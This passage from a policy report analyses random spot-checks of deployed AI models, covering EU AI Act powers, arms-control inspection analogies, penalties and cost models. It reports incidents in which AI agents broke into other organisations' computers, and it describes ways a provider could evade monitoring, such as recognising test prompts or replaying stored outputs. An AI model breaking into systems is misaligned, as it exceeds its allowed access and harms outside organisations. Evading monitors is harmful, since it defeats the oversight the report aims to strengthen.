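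The provider need not know when each question arrives. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including access to the weights and the hosting infrastructure. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track the Commission's use of the model. A single decision could perhaps give the Commission access for several months, so that it could test the model at random times. The regulation neither provides for this nor rules it out. But the provider would still know which channel the Commission was using, so the Commission would need answers from ordinary accounts for comparison.

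The powers over systems are broader. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that companies build on their own models. Digital Policy Alert dates these powers from 2 August 2026. The law's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives the AI Office the powers that national authorities have over ordinary products. According to an official summary of the 2019 product law, also on EUR-Lex, those authorities can inspect sites unannounced and acquire samples anonymously. The AI Act allows authorities to use both powers remotely. For a chatbot, the natural equivalent of an anonymous sample is an anonymous conversation, which is nearly a spot-check.

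No court has decided whether a conversation counts as a sample. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that where the law sets conditions on one of the AI Office's powers, the office may not avoid them by using a related power. The Omnibus sets conditions for inspections but none for anonymous samples, which favours the AI Office. A provider could still argue that repeated questioning amounts to an inspection, in which case the AI Office would have to tell the provider the inspection's subject and purpose.

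The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to models, while the rules for systems cover other matters, such as a ban on generating intimate images of people without their consent. Most rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. The AI Office therefore has a stronger case for anonymously checking whether a chatbot produces banned images than for checking whether it helps with a biological weapon. But the office may use what it learns for any purpose of the AI Act, so a worrying answer from the chatbot could justify a formal evaluation of the model.

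During an on-site inspection, officials may enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if someone obstructs them. These powers cover only premises in the EU. If a provider keeps its servers and engineers in California, a surprise visit to its Dublin office may reveal little about the models it is serving.

Two milder powers over systems may be more useful. The AI Office can order a provider to retain data and documents, which could support a holding time for old versions. If a provider offers promises during an investigation, the AI Office can also make them legally binding. For example, a provider might offer to keep a declaration log and accept random checks for two years, and the AI Office could make that promise binding and fine the provider for breaking it. A similar procedure exists for models that pose systemic risks. Binding promises are probably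 the quickest route to a trial of spot-checks in the EU because they need no new law.

### What providers must do when they update a model

The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under its safety chapter, they give the AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. If a change seriously undermines that explanation, they have to reassess the risks and update the report. If they make the change deliberately, they must do both before releasing it. They also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

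A spot-check could help enforce this rule, but the provider decides which changes are serious enough to report. OpenAI expected the sycophantic GPT-4o update to make only a subtle difference, and a provider with that expectation might conclude that it did not have to report the update to the AI Office. A declaration log would remove this discretion by recording every change.

### How the EU has used its powers so far

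The Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. It describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Starting with dialogue is a sensible way to settle what a rule means, but it gives a provider time to reverse an undeclared change.

The European Commission sent its first formal information requests that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

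OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had so far found no breach and imposed no sanction. It also described a dispute over whether the AI Act applies, since the law generally exempts testing before release. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

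No model evaluation or fine appears to have followed by early December. The EU's power to inspect a served model is therefore untested, and nobody knows how quickly the AI Office could use it. The Omnibus suggests the process could be slow, because it gives the office up to four months to say whether it will act when a national authority asks it to look into a suspect system.

### Fines and corrective measures

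According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. That is about 11 days' revenue, so the fine may not outweigh the gains from a violation that earns money every day.

A provider is liable for a fine only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the fine must reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. Refusing access for an evaluation and giving the Commission misleading information are separate offences with the same maximum fine.

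The Commission can also request changes to the service. Its *Article 93* page lists measures to comply with the rules, measures to reduce a serious risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before opening proceedings. If there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, it can issue an interim order keeping the model off the market on the basis of an apparent breach.

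A fine takes longer because the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The provider can also see the documents those findings mention. The Commission has five years from the day the breach ended to impose the fine. It could therefore punish an undisclosed change that an inspector discovered two years later, but only if someone had kept the evidence. This is a good reason to keep log entries and test results much longer than working copies of old versions.

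### American laws and company promises

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, which can examine a year's records but give the provider time to prepare. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and the state's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Spot-checks would need qualified, independent testers of this kind, but also someone with the authority to send them unannounced.

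The companies' promises last only as long as the companies agree to keep them. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that leading American AI companies had signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had also promised that month to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and that OpenAI had pledged to match it.

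Embedded evaluators could be more useful than the accord. They could watch new versions go into service, compare them with the log and test models the public cannot reach, without a surprise visit. But the company controls their access, and evaluators who work beside its staff every day may grow reluctant to accuse them. An outside inspector could check the evaluators' reports against the answers the model gives to ordinary accounts. If a company broke its promise, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against it for deceiving customers, but that is a much weaker threat than a fine written into law.

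### What arms-control treaties teach about notice

Agreements between states vary widely in how much warning they give an inspected party. Under the standard IAEA agreement, inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice of some routine inspections and a week's notice of others. Sokolski, in *IAEA INSPECTIONS AND SAFEGAURDS*, objects that such visits are hardly a surprise. States also approve the individual inspectors and may send officials to accompany them, as long as this does not delay the work.

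The same agreement allows the IAEA to make some routine inspections without notice, choosing them by random sampling. An IAEA guide (2014) describes the preparation this takes. At some sites, inspectors hand over the notification when they arrive at the gate. The operator must already have agreed a procedure for admitting them, and often tests it in field trials. Some national laws require a government representative at every inspection, so several states changed their laws to let the operator stand in until the representative arrives.

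Operators may accept surprise visits because the alternatives are more disruptive. The IAEA describes a site where inspectors had to be present throughout every transfer of spent fuel into storage. If the equipment broke down, the inspectors waited for days or even weeks. The IAEA replaced their constant presence with cameras, an electronic mailbox and unannounced inspections, so the operator no longer had to wait for inspectors before moving fuel. An AI provider might similarly prefer random checks to waiting for approval of every update.

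For AI, the amount of notice should depend on what the inspector needs to access. Inspectors need not give notice to query the service that is open to the public. For a visit to the provider's premises, 24 hours' notice might be reasonable if the evidence is already in the declaration log. The provider should be able to object to an individual inspector, for instance over links to a competitor, but only before a check. The EU already examines an expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months, and it can keep a standing list of approved experts, which would save time when a check was due.

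### What they teach about quotas and refusals

New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, with up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at other sites. The quota protected both militaries from constant disruption, but it also let the inspected side know how many visits remained. A regime for hosted AI models could also cap visits to a provider's premises to limit disruption, but it has no need to cap remote checks, which disrupt nothing.

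Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was exempting its sites from inspection. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the following month. The treaty had no court or police that could make Russia reopen its bases, so the United States could only withhold its own cooperation in return. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Similarly, an AI provider that can refuse checks without penalty will have the most reason to refuse them when it has something to hide.

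The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger formal right to inspect. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site in another member's territory. The accused state cannot veto the inspection, and the treaty organisation's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. Yet no member is known to have demanded one. A member that does so openly accuses another government, which may retaliate, and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser.

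An inspectorate that could act only on suspicion might hesitate to challenge a powerful company. Choosing checks by lottery avoids this problem because the inspectorate accuses nobody and does not need to justify a check.

Challenge inspections would also be too slow for a deployed AI model. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. These periods add up to five days, about as long as OpenAI served the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

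### From a confirmed failure to a penalty

After an inspector has confirmed an alarm using fresh answers from the model, protecting users and punishing the provider should proceed separately, because users need protection within hours and a penalty requires evidence and a fair hearing. The deadlines below are suggestions, and the last column gives the closest existing EU power.

| Step | Deadline | Closest EU power |
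|---|---|---|
| The provider preserves the version and its records | Immediately | Order to retain data (systems only) |
| The provider explains what changed, when and why | 24 hours | Information request |
| An inspector runs a full retest | 14 days | Model evaluation |
| The provider restricts the service or restores an approved version | 24 hours if serious harm is possible, otherwise on failing the retest | Interim order, restriction or withdrawal |
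| The inspectorate publishes the result | One week after the repair | Publication of decisions (systems only) |
| The regulator decides on a penalty | After at least 21 days for a reply | Fine |

A provider that fails a check may have an innocent explanation, such as new hardware or a mistake in the log, which the inspector can compare with the preserved records. If the service failed a safety test, the inspector should describe the type of fault and show a few of the failed questions. The inspector should keep the rest secret, because a provider that saw them all could fix only those answers and leave the underlying fault in place.

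The inspector should fully retest the exact version that failed, even if the provider has already withdrawn it. The result shows how dangerous the version was, which affects the penalty. Any repaired version must also pass a full retest before the provider releases it.

After a failed check, restoring the last approved version is usually the safest choice, but that version may contain a security flaw that the update fixed. In that case, the provider could instead switch off the affected feature or limit who can use it. An undeclared change that passes its safety tests can stay in service once the provider has logged it.

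A public notice of a failed check should tell customers who relied on an earlier test which version failed, on which dates and in what way. It should leave out any test question that would help someone obtain dangerous instructions. If the danger continues and users can protect themselves, the inspectorate should warn them at once instead of waiting for the repair.

The regulator can base the fine on how long the violation lasted, how many people it reached and whether the provider knew about it. Repeated violations should bring larger fines. The regulator should also take away whatever the provider gained from the violation, or a large company might treat the fine as a business expense.

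### Honest mistakes, self-reports and refusals

If a provider logged a change, ran the required tests and passed them, it should not pay a penalty for a fault that those tests could not detect. It should still repair the fault and help design a better test. The GPT-4o update would mostly fit this case, though a regulator might still ask whether OpenAI was negligent when it overruled testers who were uneasy about the update.

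A missing log entry is harder to excuse, because a provider could call every omission an accident. A small fixed fine for the first omission, rising with each later one, would let the regulator act without proving intent and give the provider a reason to automate its log.

Prompt self-reporting deserves a large discount, and the earlier example shows how large. The provider gained 5 by skipping a safety test and would lose 50 if caught. If it stays silent, and inspectors have a probability p of discovering the violation later, it expects

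5 − 55p.

If it reports the violation, gives up its gain and pays a reduced fine R, it ends up with −R. Reporting is therefore better only if

R < 55p − 5.

When p is 10%, R must be below 0.5, or 1% of the full penalty. When p is 50%, R can be as high as 22.5. An inspectorate that rarely catches anyone therefore has to waive almost all of the penalty to get honest reports, while one with good archives can be stricter. In either case the provider must give up its gain. Otherwise it could skip the test, profit from the early release and confess afterwards.

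A report should count as prompt only if it arrives within, say, 72 hours of the discovery and before the provider learns of a check. The regulator should give no discount for a report that answers an inspector's question. Once the scheduler publishes its random numbers, anyone can see whether a check had taken place before the report.

The penalty for refusing a check should be at least as large as the penalty for the worst result the check could reveal. Otherwise, a provider with a bad result to hide will refuse. The EU follows this principle for AI models by setting the same maximum fine for refusing a check as for failing one. For AI systems, it can also fine a provider up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses an inspection, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion.

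A provider might refuse a check less openly by suspending the inspector's accounts, limiting the number of questions or claiming that the archive is out of order. Because some breakdowns are real, the inspector should offer another way to make the same check within 24 hours. If the provider blocks that as well, the regulator should treat the check as failed and restrict the service until an inspector can complete it. A regulator in another country may be unable to enter the provider's offices or collect a fine, but it can still restrict the service in its own market.

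## Comparing the cost with retesting every update

Retesting every update costs U × C a year, where U is the number of updates a year and C is the cost of one full retest. With spot-checks, the inspector chooses the number of tests, so they save most on a service that changes often.

### How often providers update their models

OpenAI lists many of its changes publicly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and a copy that runs to mid-November, Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), together list 15 changes to the company's language models between 1 January and 17 November 2026, or about 17 a year. Seven were new models, and the other eight altered models already in service, for example by rewriting the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's personality.

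The list includes an update to GPT-6 but not GPT-6's launch. It also omits the launch of GPT-5.5 in April and the switch to GPT-5.5 Instant as the default model in May, both covered by MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026). 9to5Mac reported a revised GPT-5.6 Sol under an unchanged name, and The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reported that free users would get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by default. Adding these five missing changes brings the rate to about 23 a year. OpenAI lists new tools separately in its *ChatGPT Release Notes* (2026), where an entry for 27 October records that ChatGPT can now read iCloud mail and update calendars.

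Developers sometimes change a model by accident. On 10 January OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question in two of its settings, and unintentionally shortened it in a third. It corrected the mistake 25 days later. With twelve random checks a year, there would have been a 57% chance of at least one falling within those 25 days, though only a test that measured thinking time would have detected the change.

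Models sold through an API change less often. In the four-month study by Chauvin and colleagues, endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes a year. The rate was 2.2 at the provider Fireworks, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. The eight changes in their later study amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year.

The 50 updates a year in the earlier examples are therefore a guess at the true total for a large chatbot, roughly twice what an outsider can count.

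### What the tests cost

Change tests cost almost nothing. The table uses the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues assumed, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

| Change test | One test | One test a day for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Border inputs | 0.03 cents | $0.09 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.03 cents | $0.12 |
| Text comparison | 33 cents | $119 |
| 100 algebra questions | 75 cents | $273 |

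A public body could easily afford even the expensive tests. A monitoring project called DailyBench ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day. Chauvin and colleagues report that it closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. An inspectorate could run it for a year for less than $2,000.

The fees for asking safety questions are also small. GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, according to Releasebot. At those prices, asking 3,000 questions of 100 tokens each and getting answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $8. Tasks that a model works on alone for hours use far more tokens, but much of the cost of a full retest is probably for the time of experts who design the tests, try to break the model and judge its answers.

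C depends on how many dangers the tests cover and how much of the work experts do by hand, so the calculations below mostly leave it as a symbol. Where they need a number, they assume a full retest takes ten people two weeks, or 100 person-days.

### The cost model

A year of spot-checks costs

rC + nk + aF + A,

where r is the number of random checks with full safety tests, n is the number of change tests and k the cost of each, a is the number of alarms and F the cost of following one up, and A is the fixed cost of running the declaration log, the archive and the random draw.

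For 50 updates and 12 random checks, counting only the full tests for now, retesting every update comes to 50C and the random checks come to 12C, or 24% as much. If each full test takes 100 person-days, the random checks take 1,200 person-days instead of 5,000, or between five and six full-time staff instead of about 23.

The cheaper regime also detects less. If the tests never miss, retesting catches every declared fault before anyone uses the new version. Twelve random checks have a 64% chance of catching a fault that lasts 30 days and a 9% chance of catching one that lasts three. Matching a higher detection goal uses up the saving:

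| Goal | Random checks needed | Cost compared with 50 retests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of catching a 30-day fault | 9 | 18% |
| 90% chance of catching a 30-day fault | 27 | 54% |
| 50% chance of catching a 5-day fault | 51 | 102% |
| 50% chance of catching a 3-day fault | 84 | 168% |
| 90% chance of catching a 3-day fault | 279 | 558% |

An inspector who wants to find brief faults in declared updates should test the updates. Random checks of the live service are cost-effective only for deterrence or for finding faults that last longer than about five days. Krieger defines an efficient inspection strategy as one that makes the inspected state comply at minimum cost. The 12 checks do well by that standard because they are just enough to deter a deliberate three-day violation when the penalty is ten times the gain.

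### When the saving disappears

The saving depends most on the number of updates:

| Updates per year | Cost of 12 random checks compared with retesting every update |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12% |
| 50 | 24% |
| 23 (OpenAI's rate, with the five missing changes) | 52% |
| 17 (OpenAI's rate from its model notes alone) | 71% |
| 12 | 100% |
| 6 (roughly DeepSeek's rate for "deepseek-chat") | 200% |

For an API model that changes once or twice a year, monthly random safety tests are a waste of money. The inspector should run a daily test to detect whether the model has changed, and retest it for safety when it has.

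Changing C does not affect these percentages, because it scales the cost of both regimes equally, but it matters once A is included. Suppose the log, the archive and the draw need two full-time staff, or about 440 person-days a year. If a full retest takes 100 person-days, these staff add 4.4C and raise the cost of spot-checks from 24% to 33% of the cost of retesting every update. If automation cuts a full retest to 10 person-days, they add 44C, and spot-checks become more expensive than retesting every update. The two regimes cost the same when a full retest takes about 12 person-days.

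False alarms can also eliminate the saving. Suppose the inspector runs one change test a day and does a full retest after every alarm. A false alarm rate of 5% would cause 18 unnecessary retests a year and raise the total cost to about 60% of the cost of retesting every update. A rate of just over 10% would eliminate the saving. If the inspector tests 30 combinations of product and region every day, a false alarm rate of 0.35% would eliminate it.

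Repeating the change test after each alarm cuts the 18 unnecessary retests to about one. With 30 combinations, one repeat still leaves 27 unnecessary retests a year, so a second repeat is worthwhile and cuts them to between one and two. The repeats add only a few dollars a year with the cheapest change tests.

### Where randomness is worth most

An inspector has no reason to limit how often they run a change test that costs a fraction of a cent. If the test runs every day, it will run at least once during any undeclared change that lasts a full day, so a provider gains nothing by guessing the date. Random timing matters for the safety tests, because experts cannot carry them out every day.

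A daily change test still needs unpredictable prompts. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise the monitoring requests and answer only those consistently, or return stored log probabilities. They think the risk of exposure would discourage this, but an inspector can make it harder by drawing prompts from a large stock. They tried 20,000 short prompts three times each on small open models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model. Those 60,000 requests would cost about a dollar at GPT-4.1 prices. Even the smallest stock would last three weeks at five prompts a day without repeats.

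One-token tests cannot detect changes that leave the first token unaffected, however many prompts they use. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could shorten its answers at busy times without affecting the first token. Such a test might have missed the accidental cut in GPT-5.2's thinking time for the same reason. Some of the daily tests should therefore collect whole answers and record their length and how long they took.

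The inspector's choice of account also affects which updates they can detect. On 29 October OpenAI updated GPT-6 to make it more concise and less flattering, but only for people on its Free and Go plans or not signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got the change only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limit. An inspector who always used a Plus account and stayed within the limit would have missed the update. Testing every type of account each day is affordable, and switching between many accounts of each type makes the inspector harder to recognise.

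### Fewer and more thorough checks

Fewer, more thorough random visits save nuclear inspectors effort because each visit has an overhead, a result that Sanborn and Lu credit to Lu.

A simple model shows how the saving depends on that overhead. Suppose each visit costs f for travel and preparation, plus v × s for testing with sensitivity s. A year of r visits costs

r(f + vs) = rf + vrs.

If the inspector makes fewer visits but keeps rs constant, the first term shrinks, the second stays the same, and the chance of catching a short violation hardly changes. If f is 2 person-days and v is 10, 24 visits with a sensitivity of 0.4 take 144 person-days, while 12 visits with a sensitivity of 0.8 take 120 and detect slightly more.

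When the inspector works remotely and f is close to zero, both plans take 96 person-days, so spot-checks save no work. They can even take more work than retesting every update, because the work needed grows with sensitivity. Finding a fault that one prompt in 1,000 triggers takes about ten times as many prompts as finding one that one prompt in 100 triggers.

The overhead returns when a check needs specialists. Sanborn and Lu cite a 1988 study by Markin, which found that randomly choosing which facilities or groups of material to verify can improve detection for the same total effort, provided that access to each takes a fixed amount of work, such as travel or calibrating an instrument. Visiting all of them and randomly varying the effort spent on each brings no such gain. As long as the provider doesn't know which team is coming, an AI inspector could likewise assemble the biology team for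 one check and the cyber-security team for another, instead of bringing in every team for a brief look each time.

How much random spot-checks save in practice is uncertain, and the results below all come from models of inspections. Lu and Teichmann, in *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections*, expected appreciable improvements from preliminary estimates, and Lu, in *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time*, wrote of "possible significant savings". *Reduced Frequency Unannounced Verification Model Generalization* (1988) still found a saving after allowing for false alarms.

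A trial in Canada gives a better idea of how much work inspectors can save by not verifying every movement of uranium. According to Sanborn and Lu, checking all the uranium that moved between the plants in the trial would have taken 250 to 1,000 inspector-days a year. The IAEA instead took stock at all the sites at nearly the same time, which added eight days. Testing the live service instead of each update is similar, but it can miss an unsafe change that the provider has already reversed, whereas stolen uranium would still be missing on the day of the count.

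### Harm before detection

Spot-checks find a fault only after people have started using the faulty version. Suppose a fault would last T days if no inspector found it, and the provider repairs it as soon as one does. On a constant-rate schedule with an average of λ checks a day, its average time in service is

(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ.

With 12 checks a year, λ is 12/365, and the formula gives:

| Time in service without checks | Average time with 12 checks a year | Exposure avoided |
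|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2.9 days | 5% |
| 5 days | 4.6 days | 8% |
| 30 days | 19 days | 36% |
| 90 days | 29 days | 68% |

The checks catch a 30-day fault 63% of the time but avoid only 36% of the exposure, because the fault has usually been live for a while before the check. A provider's own monitoring can be much faster, since it covers all the traffic. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools detected a rise in flagged content.

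If harm builds up steadily and stops when the provider repairs the fault, a designer can calculate how many checks are worth paying for. Suppose one such fault appears each year, does harm worth h a day and lasts until an inspector finds it. The average wait is 365/r days, so checks and harm together cost

rC + 365h/r.

This is lowest when r = √(365h/C). If the harm from one day of the fault equals 0.4 times the cost of a full retest, the best number is about 12 checks a year. A fault that does four times as much harm a day justifies only twice as many checks.

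### Which updates to test before release

A full retest before release is worth its cost if

p × s × H > C,

where p is the chance that the update contains a serious fault, s is the sensitivity of the retest and H is the harm the fault would do if the provider released it.

For the reversible fault above, 12 random checks a year limit the average harm to 30 days at 0.4C a day, or 12C. A retest before release with a sensitivity of 0.8 is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is above about 10%. Few routine updates are likely to be that risky.

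Now suppose a fault causes 1,000C of irreversible harm, all in its first three days. Random checks avoid only about 5% of exposure to a three-day fault, so they hardly reduce H. The retest is worth its cost if the chance of the fault is above roughly 1 in 800. The 1,000C is only an example, and doubling the harm would halve that threshold.

The provider should therefore run a full retest before release whenever an update could cause serious harm that a later repair would not undo. Such updates include:

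- new weights that make the model noticeably better at tasks such as designing pathogens or breaking into computers;
- a looser filter against catastrophic misuse, or a new routing rule that lets questions avoid the filter;
- a tool that lets the model take actions nobody can reverse, such as sending money or deleting files;
- weights that anyone can download, like the two models OpenAI released in August 2025, because the provider cannot recall the copies.

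The size of a change doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. A developer need not wait for a retest before returning to an approved version, because a delay would prolong the harm from the newer one.

Providers will be tempted to describe risky updates as routine, because a full retest costs money and delays the release. They should therefore record in the log entry which category they chose and why, and the inspector should treat a dishonest classification as a violation in itself.

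### A mixed regime

The table shows one way to combine these methods for a service with 50 updates a year, of which five could do irreversible harm.

| Part of the regime | Amount per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full retest before release | 5 updates | 5C |
| Full safety tests of the live service at random times | 12 checks | 12C |
| Automated safety questions at random times | 52 checks | 0.2C |
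| Daily change tests, with a full retest after each confirmed undeclared change | 365 tests, 2 retests | 2C |
| Log, archive and random draw | 2 staff | 4.4C |
| **Total** | | **23.6C** |

Each automated check sends 3,000 questions for about $8. If a grading program wrongly marks 1% of the answers as bad, an expert has to read about 30 answers per check. At five minutes per answer, reading them for 52 checks a year takes about 16 working days.

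The whole regime costs 47% as much as 50 full retests, about twice the 24% in the simple example. If one update in ten still needs a retest before release, the regime saves money only above about 21 updates a year, which is close to OpenAI's visible rate. But retesting every update would also need the log and the daily change tests to catch undeclared changes. When both approaches include those costs, the break-even point falls to about 14 updates a year.

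This money pays for a full retest of the riskiest updates before anyone uses them, and a daily test for undeclared changes. Routine declared updates have the weakest protection. If one of them contains a fault that 3,000 automated questions would reveal, the 52 automated checks have a 35% chance of catching it within three days and a 99% chance within 30 days. If only experts would find the fault, the chance of catching it falls to 9% within three days and 63% within 30.
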